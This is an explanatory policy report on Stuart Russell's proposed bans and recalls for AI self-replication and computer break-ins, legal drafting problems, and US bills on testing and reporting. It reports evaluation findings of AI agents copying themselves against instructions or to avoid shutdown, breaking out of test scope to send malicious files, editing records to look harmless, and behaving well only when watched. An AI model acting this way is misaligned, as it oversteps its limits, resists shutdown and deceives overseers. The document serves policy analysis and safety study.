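# Bans on dangerous AI behavior and forced withdrawal of AI models in bills before the US Congress

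## What Stuart Russell asked Congress to do in 2023

On July 25, 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked senators to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through behavioral bans and mandatory recalls. A behavioral ban outlaws something an AI system does, such as copying itself onto another machine without a person's authorization, whatever the system's size or purpose. A mandatory recall is a legal duty to withdraw a system already in use, imposed by statute or by a government agency's order. Bills introduced in Congress since then have included parts of his request, usually in altered form.

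Russell testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said at the start that the aim was to write "real laws, enforceable laws" (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary promises to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team their new models, or have testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, giving "significant attention" to several risks, including a model's capacity to copy itself and its usefulness for hacking. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and no company promised to withhold or withdraw a model that did badly. Blumenthal called the promises "unspecific and unenforceable."

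### The parts of the proposal

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* recommends immediately removing from the market any AI system that exhibits unacceptable behavior, and possibly fining its provider. It names two such behaviors from the standpoint of technical safety. One is self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another machine without a person's authorization. The other is "cyberinfiltration", in which the system gains access to a computer without its owner's authorization. Russell did not define either term, and both are difficult to define in a statute.

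Russell also proposed a rule against defaming real people, citing chatbots that had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Another rule might stop systems from revealing secret or proprietary information accidentally included in their training data. Earlier in the testimony, Russell listed help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks of existing systems, and also said that systems that provide it cannot stay on the market. His evidence included an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders.

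Chatbots already showed some of these behaviors in mid-2023. They were defaming people, and Russell wrote that training on human feedback made racist remarks and bioweapons advice rarer without eliminating them. Read literally, the defamation rule would have forced ChatGPT off the market at once, and very likely its rivals too. No commercial chatbot was known to break the rule on self-replication.

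Withdrawal stops a company from supplying a system, but copies may still be running somewhere. Russell therefore also proposed a termination obligation, which he called a "kill switch" in his spoken testimony. Providers would have to build a mechanism that demonstrably shuts down the system and any copies or active programs it has created, and use it if they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication.

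Russell took the idea from guidelines that his testimony credits to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington. The center's *The Universal Guidelines for AI After 5 Years (2018-2023)* (2023) attributes them to a wider circle of computer scientists, human rights experts, advocates and scientific societies. The original wording, in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is looser than Russell's. It requires an institution to terminate a system "if human control of the system is no longer possible." By then the institution may be unable to terminate the system, and people can dispute whether control has been lost. Self-replication could happen earlier, and investigators can look for it in a server's records.

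Finally, Russell reported that many AI researchers want a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, and in a footnote he suggested a narrower ban, on AI in the nuclear launch chain. He wrote that a general ban on autonomous weapons looked politically difficult, whereas the United States and China had both stated that AI should not take part in deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

In his spoken testimony, Russell reduced the nuclear idea to half a sentence. *AI Regulation*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley center he directs, omits the idea from its version of his opening statement. That version also has "removed from the market" where the official transcript has "recalled". The word "recall", which later gave the proposal its name, comes from what he said at the hearing.

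### Why a list of forbidden acts

Russell had spent a decade working on how to keep control of machines more capable than people, a problem that has little to do with defamation. The list makes more sense as a fallback after two better laws had proved impossible to write.

Ideally, a law would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk, but Russell wrote that nobody knew how to define those systems, or how to identify the earlier systems that would lead to them if developed further. A second kind of law would require developers to follow a design with known safety properties, as regulators do with standard nuclear power plants, but no such design existed for AI. Russell wrote that the available methods for making a trained model safer were so porous that, if they were reactors, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently."

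Russell proposed minimum conditions that his testimony calls "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. A system that breaks into other computers fails one of these conditions, but a system that doesn't may still be dangerous in ways that nobody has thought to forbid.

Russell testified that providers should have to show that a system meets the criteria before they sell or deploy it. He pointed out that governments treat nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches this way. He accepted that systems whose providers cannot show this would stay off the market.

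Lawyers would call this a preference for rules over standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what counts as a violation. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or an agency to decide afterwards whether the conduct was acceptable. Rules are easier to predict and enforce, but they miss conduct their drafters did not foresee and penalize harmless conduct, such as speeding on an empty road. Standards adapt better, but each case has to be argued. A behavioral ban is a kind of bright-line prohibition, a rule that forbids an act outright without weighing harms and benefits each time. Russell's testimony also calls for licensing of providers and for a new agency with power to make rules, because he thought the field was moving too fast for Congress to keep a list of bans current through legislation alone.

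FedScoop's *Billions flooding into private AI creation poses regulatory challenge, lawmakers told* (2023) highlighted another reason Russell gave under questioning for an "involuntary recall", which was that it would push companies to spend their own money on safety. Investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into start-ups working on general-purpose AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no agency could match that. Under a recall, a company would lose its product until it could demonstrate that the system would never repeat the violation, and it might go out of business in the meantime. Russell argued that companies would therefore spend money to find out how their systems work, or redesign them so that they could understand them.

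The incentive depends on developers being able to return a recalled model to the market. Russell said the workings of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were "largely impossible to understand", so in 2023 no developer could have shown that one would *never* repeat a prohibited behavior. For those models, a recall would have amounted to a permanent ban. Russell seems to have accepted this. In his opening statement, he anticipates the complaint that preventing such behavior is too hard and replies, "This is no excuse." A legislator who wanted the products to stay on sale would need to set a lower standard for their return, which would weaken the incentive.

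Russell still takes this approach. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said general-purpose systems can do harm in so many ways that a law can hardly list them all, and proposed "behavioral red lines" instead.

### Behavior, capability, use and computing power

A law on AI has to say which systems it covers. The four common ways to do so all came up at the July hearing, and they differ mainly in what a regulator has to establish before acting.

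- Behavior is what a system has done. The regulator needs evidence of an event, such as an unauthorized copy on a server. Unless the event took place in a controlled test, some harm may already have followed.
- Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not it has ever done it. A capability ban can apply before any harm, but it depends on tests, and a test that fails to bring out an ability does not prove that the ability is absent.
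- Use is the purpose to which people put a system. Blumenthal's opening list of possible rules included legal limits on uses related to elections and to nuclear warfare. This works for a known danger in a known setting and is less suited to a model that people can turn to almost anything.
- Computing power is the amount of calculation that went into training a model. A developer knows the figure before releasing anything, which makes it convenient, but it only stands in for danger. Amodei told the subcommittee that the efficiency of training algorithms was roughly doubling every year, and at that rate a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

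Bills often combine these, for instance by choosing which developers must run tests based on computing power, and what the tests look for based on capability.

### Bengio's licenses and Amodei's tests

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and a pioneer of deep learning, feared the same acts as Russell. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) raised the possibility that a highly capable AI with internet access could "infiltrate other computers and replicate itself" to avoid a shutdown. His proposed remedies would apply well before such an act. He wanted licenses for the companies and people who handle highly capable systems, independent audits, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Only license holders would have access to the most advanced models. He also proposed a capability ban, which would prohibit systems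 with dangerous capabilities under criminal law.

Bengio praised a Canadian bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as a model for legislation because it set high-level objectives and left the details to regulations that officials could revise. That is close to the opposite of a fixed list of forbidden acts. Elsewhere in his testimony, Bengio made an argument about the goals people give to machines that also counts against such lists. No contract can foresee every circumstance, and nobody can patch every loophole in advance, so a party can follow a contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. A developer could do the same with a statute that forbids two acts. Russell would presumably reply that the list was only ever a minimum.

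Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that new models pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release to customers or the public. The tests would first cover biological, cyber and radiological misuse, and could also measure whether a system can escape human control. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, oversee the testing. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

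Amodei also conceded a point that helps Russell's case. He wrote that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that it was hard to learn what bad behavior a system is capable of without deploying it widely. If so, some dangerous models will pass. Under oath at the hearing, Amodei, the head of an AI company, predicted that tests would wrongly clear a system at least once and perhaps repeatedly. He agreed that the law needs a way to recall or modify such a system afterwards, as a backstop to testing. Russell, in turn, supported third-party testing and licensing. The witnesses differed in which measures they relied on most, and only Russell relied so heavily on bans on named acts.

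### How the senators answered

Blumenthal noted that Microsoft had proposed a similar shutdown mechanism, called "safety brakes," and asked whether a law should require it. Amodei agreed. Blumenthal then asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. All three witnesses were in favor, and Russell added that reporting has to come before any involuntary recall.

Blumenthal was sympathetic to the idea of recalls but wary. He and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had both been state attorneys general, and Blumenthal remembered product recalls that many consumers ignored. He said the concept was good, "but there have to be teeth to it", and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat." The comparison with product recalls fits AI only in part. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch the model off without its customers' help.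 Once outsiders have downloaded the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it. Amodei told the senators that after such a release, control is "entirely out of your hands."

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Russell proposed creating a regulatory agency and taking systems off the market if they commit unacceptable acts. Hawley replied "Very good" and went on to the next witness. In more than two hours, no senator asked which acts should be on the list, how a law would define them, or what would count as proof. Blumenthal's list of emerging bipartisan standards, which he read out before the witnesses spoke, included licensing, testing, transparency and limits on certain uses, but no behavioral ban.

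### The December 2023 statement

Russell returned to the Senate on December 6, 2023, for a forum on risk and "doomsday scenarios". In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) called the forbidden behaviors "red lines" and reduced his argument to one principle, that developers must demonstrate to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it. Because "safe" was still too vague to enforce, he argued, developers should at least prove that the system will not cross the red lines. The list kept self-replication, break-ins and defamation, and added the disclosure of classified information. It did not include help with biological weapons, although the statement names that danger in a brief summary of risks.

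The largest addition concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The duty to terminate and withdraw would apply to every copy of these models. Each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down, a power that July's proposal had left with the provider.

It is hard to see how this could stop a determined user. The same statement calls it "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from open-source models, and a person who can do that could probably delete a shutdown routine too. In July Russell had already judged that policing the spread of software was essentially impossible. His longer-term proposal was to change the hardware so that computers would run only programs that came with a proof of their own safety.

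### How a bill becomes law, or lapses

Neither testimony nor a forum statement binds anyone. For a proposal like Russell's to take effect, a member of the House or Senate has to introduce it as a bill. This takes little more than a willing sponsor, so an introduced bill shows only what its sponsors want. The chamber's leadership refers the bill to a committee, and most bills go no further. A committee has "reported" a bill when a majority of its members vote to send it to the full chamber. Congress has enacted the bill once both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or lets it become law without a signature, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

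Members with a narrow proposal often try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy for the Defense Department and authorizes its spending. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Because the act is so likely to pass, members use it for provisions that might never get a vote on their own.

A bill also lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, however far it has advanced. Its sponsor can reintroduce the text in the next Congress, but the process starts over. Russell testified to the 118th Congress, which ended on January 3, 2025. The 119th ends on January 3, 2027.

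## Writing a legal ban on self-replication and computer break-ins

Russell told Congress to forbid self-replication and computer break-ins by AI systems, but he did not define either act. Data centers routinely copy software between machines, and security firms break into computers as part of their business. A statute has to distinguish this ordinary work from the acts Russell feared, in words that companies can follow and courts can apply.

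### What the statute has to settle

The drafter has to decide what counts as copying. It could mean moving a file of model weights, starting the model on a new machine, or leaving behind a system that keeps running after the original shuts down. If the offense begins with the file transfer, the government can step in early, but the ban also covers routine backups. If it begins only with an independent running copy, an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, often for hours without supervision) can complete most of an escape before anyone has broken the law. Punishing attempts would partly solve this problem by covering cases such as an escape that failed because the network dropped, which is nearly as good a warning as a successful one.

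An AI system cannot pay a fine, so the law must place the duty on the developer that trained it, the operator that runs it or the user who gave it the task. In his testimony, Russell put the duty on the provider, which for a service like ChatGPT is both developer and operator. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell wrote with eight co-authors, spreads responsibility across developers, deployers and end users. This is fair because each controls something the others do not, but it also makes it easier for each to blame the other two. Downloadable models are the hardest case because the person who removes the safety training may have no connection to the developer.

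Intent matters less for a recall than for criminal punishment. Carmakers recall cars with faulty brakes whatever anyone intended, and an AI recall could likewise require only proof that the system did what the law forbids. Criminal punishment usually requires a guilty state of mind, and when an AI agent acts unprompted, there may be nobody who has one. A workable statute would probably require withdrawal after any violation but punish only people who knew of the danger or ignored it.

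Drafters must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Russell wanted providers to show before release that their systems met the criteria. After an incident, the government would ordinarily have to prove its case, often from server logs that the company holds. A statute could split the burden by requiring the government to show that a copy ran on a certain machine, and then requiring the company to show who authorized it. This could work for licenses and recalls. It would work badly in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove every element of the offense, which would include the lack of authorization.

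The drafter also has to define authorization and say whether researchers may provoke the behavior to study it.

### A one-sentence ban on self-replication

A drafter who followed Russell's testimony closely might start with this sentence:

> No provider shall supply an AI system that makes a working copy of itself on another computer without a person's authorization.

If an engineer expands a busy AI service from ten servers to fifty, there is no violation, because the engineer ordered the copies. But if an AI agent does the scaling under a general instruction to keep the service fast, it is unclear how many copies the instruction authorizes. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models this job on a cluster of servers, with ten trials for each model. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies of their own service in every trial, but only Qwen2.5-72B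 made more than the job required, and it did so every time. The draft treats the two models alike unless the authorization states a number of copies.

In a variant of the test, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the duty to keep the service fast. Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in every trial, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet added none. Claude Sonnet 4 was restrained in the first test, but its behavior here would breach the draft. However, an administrator could delete the copies because they were on the owner's cluster, so this was not the kind of escape Russell had in mind.

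Suppose a user tells an agent to install a copy of itself. If the machine belongs to the user, this is an ordinary installation. But the draft also allows a criminal to have an agent copy itself onto a hospital's machine, because a person authorized the copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Palisade, treats deliberate release by criminals or states as one of the two main threats from self-replicating AI, along with agents that spread on their own initiative. The statute therefore needs to require consent from both the machine's owner and whoever runs the agent.

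The ban is meant to stop agents from copying their weights unprompted, but the draft covers such an agent only once the copy works. In Palisade's tests, where the agents were following instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 moved a model's weights to the target machine in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. The new copy answered queries in 29 of those 35 runs, so a ban limited to working copies would miss the other six.

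The phrase "copy of itself" is also hard to apply. Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In some runs the agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. An agent that installs a different model and gives it the agent's own instructions has arguably reproduced the part that matters without copying itself.

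The draft does not cover a model that trains a successor, because the successor has different weights. If the ban included successors, someone would have to decide which ones count, since a small model that an agent trains to sort email is no cause for alarm. The drafter could limit the rule to successors "of similar or greater ability", but a regulator would then have to measure ability before it could find a violation. Blanket approval would also weaken the ban, because a developer that lets its model run any training experiment has authorized almost any successor.

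With these repairs, the ban might read:

> No provider shall supply an AI system that runs or attempts to run a copy of itself, or a system of similar or greater ability that it has built, on any computer without express authorization from both the AI system's operator and the computer's owner.

This is about twice as long and still incomplete. It would not cover an agent that installs somebody else's model, and it would make the developer of a downloadable model answer for a criminal's use of it. Researchers who own the machines and order an agent to copy itself have authorized everything, so they need no testing exception. They do need one when they test for *unprompted* copying, which nobody has authorized. Congress could limit the exception to isolated test machines, so that it would no longer apply if the agent got out.

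### The same exercise for break-ins

The equivalent sentence for break-ins is shorter:

> No provider shall supply an AI system that gains access to a computer without the authorization of the computer's owner.

If a bank hires a security firm to attack its network and the firm uses an AI agent, there is no violation because the bank has consented. But that consent covers only the machines in the contract, and agents do not always stay within it. In August 2026 the trade news site Forkast reported on 122 cyber evaluation runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In an incident involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent got around network restrictions, sent malicious files to real people and later edited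 its earlier activity to appear harmless. A testing exception should therefore cover only named targets, not everything that happens during a test. The draft also needs to cover attempts, since sending someone a malicious file does not in itself give access to their computer.

An unprompted intrusion is a simpler case. If a user asks an agent for a report and the agent breaks into another company's server to get the figures, the draft covers the break-in even though the user's request was legitimate. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum similarly define unacceptable behaviors as things a system must not do, whether or not they serve a human request.

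The draft would not apply to simulated intrusions, because they put no outsider's computer at risk. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A regulator would surely want to act on such a result anyway. To allow that, the statute would have to treat a simulated break-in as a violation, which would mean punishing a tendency before any real intrusion.

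Authorization is unclear even in everyday use. A user might let a shopping agent log in with their password to a website whose terms forbid automated visitors. Read literally, the draft would treat this as a break-in and force the product off the market for breaching a website's terms.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already forbids

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime for people to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage one by knowingly sending it code. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and it punishes attempts. It also lets some victims sue, typically those who lost at least $5,000 within a year.

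Someone who orders an agent to break into a rival's server has committed this crime, using the agent as a tool. The statute is harder to apply when the person gave the agent a legitimate task and the agent broke in along the way. All its main offenses require a person or organization to have acted intentionally or knowingly. Recklessness is enough only for damage that follows an intentional intrusion. A company that keeps running an agent after several break-ins has been reckless about the next one, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company intended the access.

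The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which concerned a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm in 1988. It multiplied much faster than he had expected and disabled machines around the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction and held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage. An operator who asks an agent to fix a software bug does not intend it to enter other people's computers, as Morris intended his worm to do.

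Victims also cannot sue under the statute for negligent software design, but they might still bring a negligence claim under state law.

The statute also does not cover the misuse of access that someone is allowed to have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the statute because he was allowed into that part of the system, whatever his motive. An agent that misuses access its user legitimately gave it would probably fall outside the statute for the same reason.

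A behavioral ban would address the missing intent by placing a duty on the provider regardless of what anyone intended. Its treatment of security research could draw on a 2022 Justice Department policy that told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith research. The policy leaves prosecutors to judge what counts as good faith.

### How scientists have worded the red lines

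Russell returned to the subject in a 2024 paper for UNESCO, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, and then in the World Economic Forum article. By then other researchers had taken up the idea. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from Beijing. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, followed at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Russell and Bengio.

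| Statement | Copying | Computer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. | AI systems must not gain unauthorized access to computer systems. |
| IDAIS | Systems must lack the ability to copy or improve themselves unless people expressly approve and help. The rule also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. | No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. |
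| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples as of 2026 | No one may develop or deploy systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization. | No one may release, without controls, attack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. |

Read literally, the World Economic Forum wording on copying has no exception for authorized copies, so it would forbid an agent to scale its own service even when ordered to. The wording was probably meant to cover only unauthorized copies, since the article's introduction refers to "unauthorized self-replication", and in January 2025 Russell told reporters, according to China Daily, that systems should not replicate "without permission". The Beijing statement is also too broad, because it requires human assistance as well as approval, so an agent that made an approved copy without help would still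 violate it. Its rule on cyberattacks, by contrast, leaves out a quiet intrusion that causes no serious loss.

The Beijing statement also has a line on deception that the other two lack. It says no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Without a rule like this, a developer's system could pass every test by behaving well only when someone is watching.

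None of the three is a finished legal text. Russell and his co-authors write that listing a red line does not mean they want it in law, and the Global Call leaves exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. The largest difference between the three is that the World Economic Forum wording concerns what a system *does*, while the other two mostly concern what it is *able* to do. The Global Call, for example, explains "AI behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do".

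### Banning the ability or banning the act

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) describes tests at Fudan University in Shanghai of whether AI systems could copy themselves. A trial counted as successful if a running system, without human help, created another with the same functions that kept running separately from the original. A system built on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten.

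In March 2025 the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The definition of self-replication was much the same, except that the copy had to run on a target device the system could already access.

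These systems had arguably crossed the line under the Beijing wording but not under Russell's, because in the main trials the researchers owned the machines and told the systems to replicate. In the 2024 trials, the copy could stay on the original device. In one scenario in the second study, a system working on an unrelated task learned that it would be shut down, and in some runs it copied itself elsewhere without being told to. That comes much closer to the forbidden act, although the researchers had designed the situation to provoke it.

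Other researchers were less alarmed at the time. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided replication into 86 tasks and tested five leading models. The models did well on many tasks but posed no credible threat, partly because they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. Later that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings.

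By 2026, models could also carry out the break-in. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small downloadable model, broke into a server and installed a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration, it spread to three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in under three hours without further human input. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

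The targets in these tests were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and no defenses, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at the same rate. Models able to spread across cheap devices such as television boxes could follow soon after.

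*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review published the same month, is more doubtful and rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative". It drew on only two studies, which had conflicting results, and considered no system later than mid-2025. The 2026 tests have made that rating out of date for models' ability to replicate, but there is much less evidence that models try to do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

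A ban on the ability would therefore cover Qwen3.6-27B, GLM-5.2 and probably many other models, whether or not any of them has ever escaped. It would cover more models over time, since the second Fudan study found that replication succeeds more often as models become more capable in general. Because the skills involved are mostly those of a competent system administrator, the ban could in practice become a ban on any model above a certain level of competence.

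It would also produce an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate in Palisade's tests but could not reach its own weights. Whether that model is "able to copy itself" depends as much on Anthropic's security as on the model's abilities.

A ban on the act would not apply to any of the models in Palisade's tests, because the researchers had ordered and authorized every copy. It would apply to Claude Sonnet 4, which added servers against instructions. This version lets useful models that have done nothing wrong stay on the market, but it also lets a dangerous model stay until it commits the banned act.

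### Whether a behavioral ban comes too late

Russell and his co-authors argue that a good red line is clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. They add that compliance should be difficult. A rule that developers could meet by filtering a chatbot's answers would give them no reason to do the safety research Russell hoped for.

They admit that some of their other examples, such as defamation and advice on weapons, are hard to define, but they do not list self-replication or break-ins among the difficult ones. The cases above suggest that these two also have unclear edges, nearly all of which concern authorization. Still, it is far easier for a court to find out whether an operator and an owner agreed to something than whether a system is safe.

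Violations should also be visible in principle. Self-replication involves large file transfers, new programs and heavy use of graphics processors. But Air and colleagues point out that AI companies' routine transfers of large models make an illicit copy harder to spot.

The main objection to a behavioral ban is that it takes effect only after something has gone wrong. In Palisade's tests each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Few machines on the internet have the hardware these models need, which would slow the spread for now. But a recall cannot remove copies from strangers' machines, and Zhou and Freeman warn that a model spreading across household devices would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

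Defenders of behavioral bans argue that the threat of a recall deters violations before any occur. They add that monitoring software can trigger an automatic shutdown at the first sign of copying, when there may be only one copy to stop, and that early violations are likely to be clumsy and contained, so they can serve as warnings. All of this depends on someone noticing in time. Monitoring works only on machines that the provider controls, and none of this helps much with a downloaded model.

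The strongest reply is that the law can act before a violation occurs. The World Economic Forum article proposes certifying systems before release, based on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The Beijing statement likewise puts the burden of showing safety on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. No one has such a proof for today's large models, so the evidence would have to come from tests. Congress would have to decide who runs them and what result keeps a model off the market.

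## Bills that test for and report dangerous behavior instead of banning it

Bills in Congress that mention self-replication or break-ins mostly call for testing for them, studying them or reporting them. The most detailed testing bill, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced models but does not specify any test result that would keep a model off the market.

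### Which bills mention the two behaviors

Congress publishes the text of its bills but keeps no index of the AI behaviors they address. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI bills in the 119th Congress up to December 2025, gives a rough idea of what members cared about. Many entries concern deepfakes, fraud, trade with China or AI in health care. The only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is a bright-line prohibition on human conduct rather than AI behavior. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

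The bills in the table come from that tracker and from searches of news coverage and government websites, including for the term "self-replication". The table may be incomplete because the searches did not cover the full text of every bill and did not cover the 118th Congress systematically. It leaves out the AI Kill Switch Act and the bills that ban superintelligence or block releases because they go beyond testing and reporting.

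| Bill | Self-replication | Break-ins | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | The Energy Department tests for the ability and tells Congress what it finds. | The bill does not name them, but they could count as loss of control. | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act (Sherman) | A federal program develops ways to monitor for it and prevent it. | The sponsor's summary does not mention them. | No bill number in the sponsor's summary |
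| Two Sherman amendments | Congress expresses support for research on controlling it. | "Hacking" becomes part of a definition. | Dated June 18, 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers report a model's attempts to copy out its weights. | Developers report a model's attempts to get unauthorized access. | In a House committee since June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers report unauthorized removal of weights and loss of control. | Developers report them if they amount to loss of control or cause catastrophic harm. | In House committees since July 2026 |

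### Licenses and reviews in the 118th Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal's first plan was stricter than their later bill. In September 2023, about six weeks after Russell testified to their subcommittee, they published a short framework for an AI law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have needed a license from an independent oversight body. License holders would have had to test models before release and report adverse incidents. The framework did not list any behavior for which a company would lose its license. But a body that grants licenses can also refuse them, so a bad test result could have kept a model off the market.

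In November 2023 Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which sorted systems by use. Companies whose AI helped run critical infrastructure, for example, would have had to test it against federal standards and certify the results themselves. The Commerce Department could have stopped a company from deploying such a system if the company intentionally broke the act's rules, but those rules concerned testing and disclosure. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it went no further.

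Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act on December 19, 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the largest models for biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber dangers. These dangers mostly involve people using a model to cause harm, unlike Russell's two behaviors, which a model might carry out by itself. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when the 118th Congress ended.

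### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. It covers AI systems whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take more than nine months to do that many. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government.

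The threshold excludes at least one model that can already do what Russell wanted to forbid. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B broke into servers and installed working copies of itself. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for each token, or piece of a word, that it is trained on. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, but developers usually report using tens of trillions.

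Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to set up a program of standardized, classified tests to find out how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red teams would attack the models with the skill of sophisticated criminals, and independent assessors would run blind evaluations where feasible. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

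The bill defines "deploying" a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it outside the developer's custody. The definition expressly includes open-source release, the one kind of deployment that a developer cannot undo, but not a company's use of a model on its own servers. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before they start training a system or using it internally.

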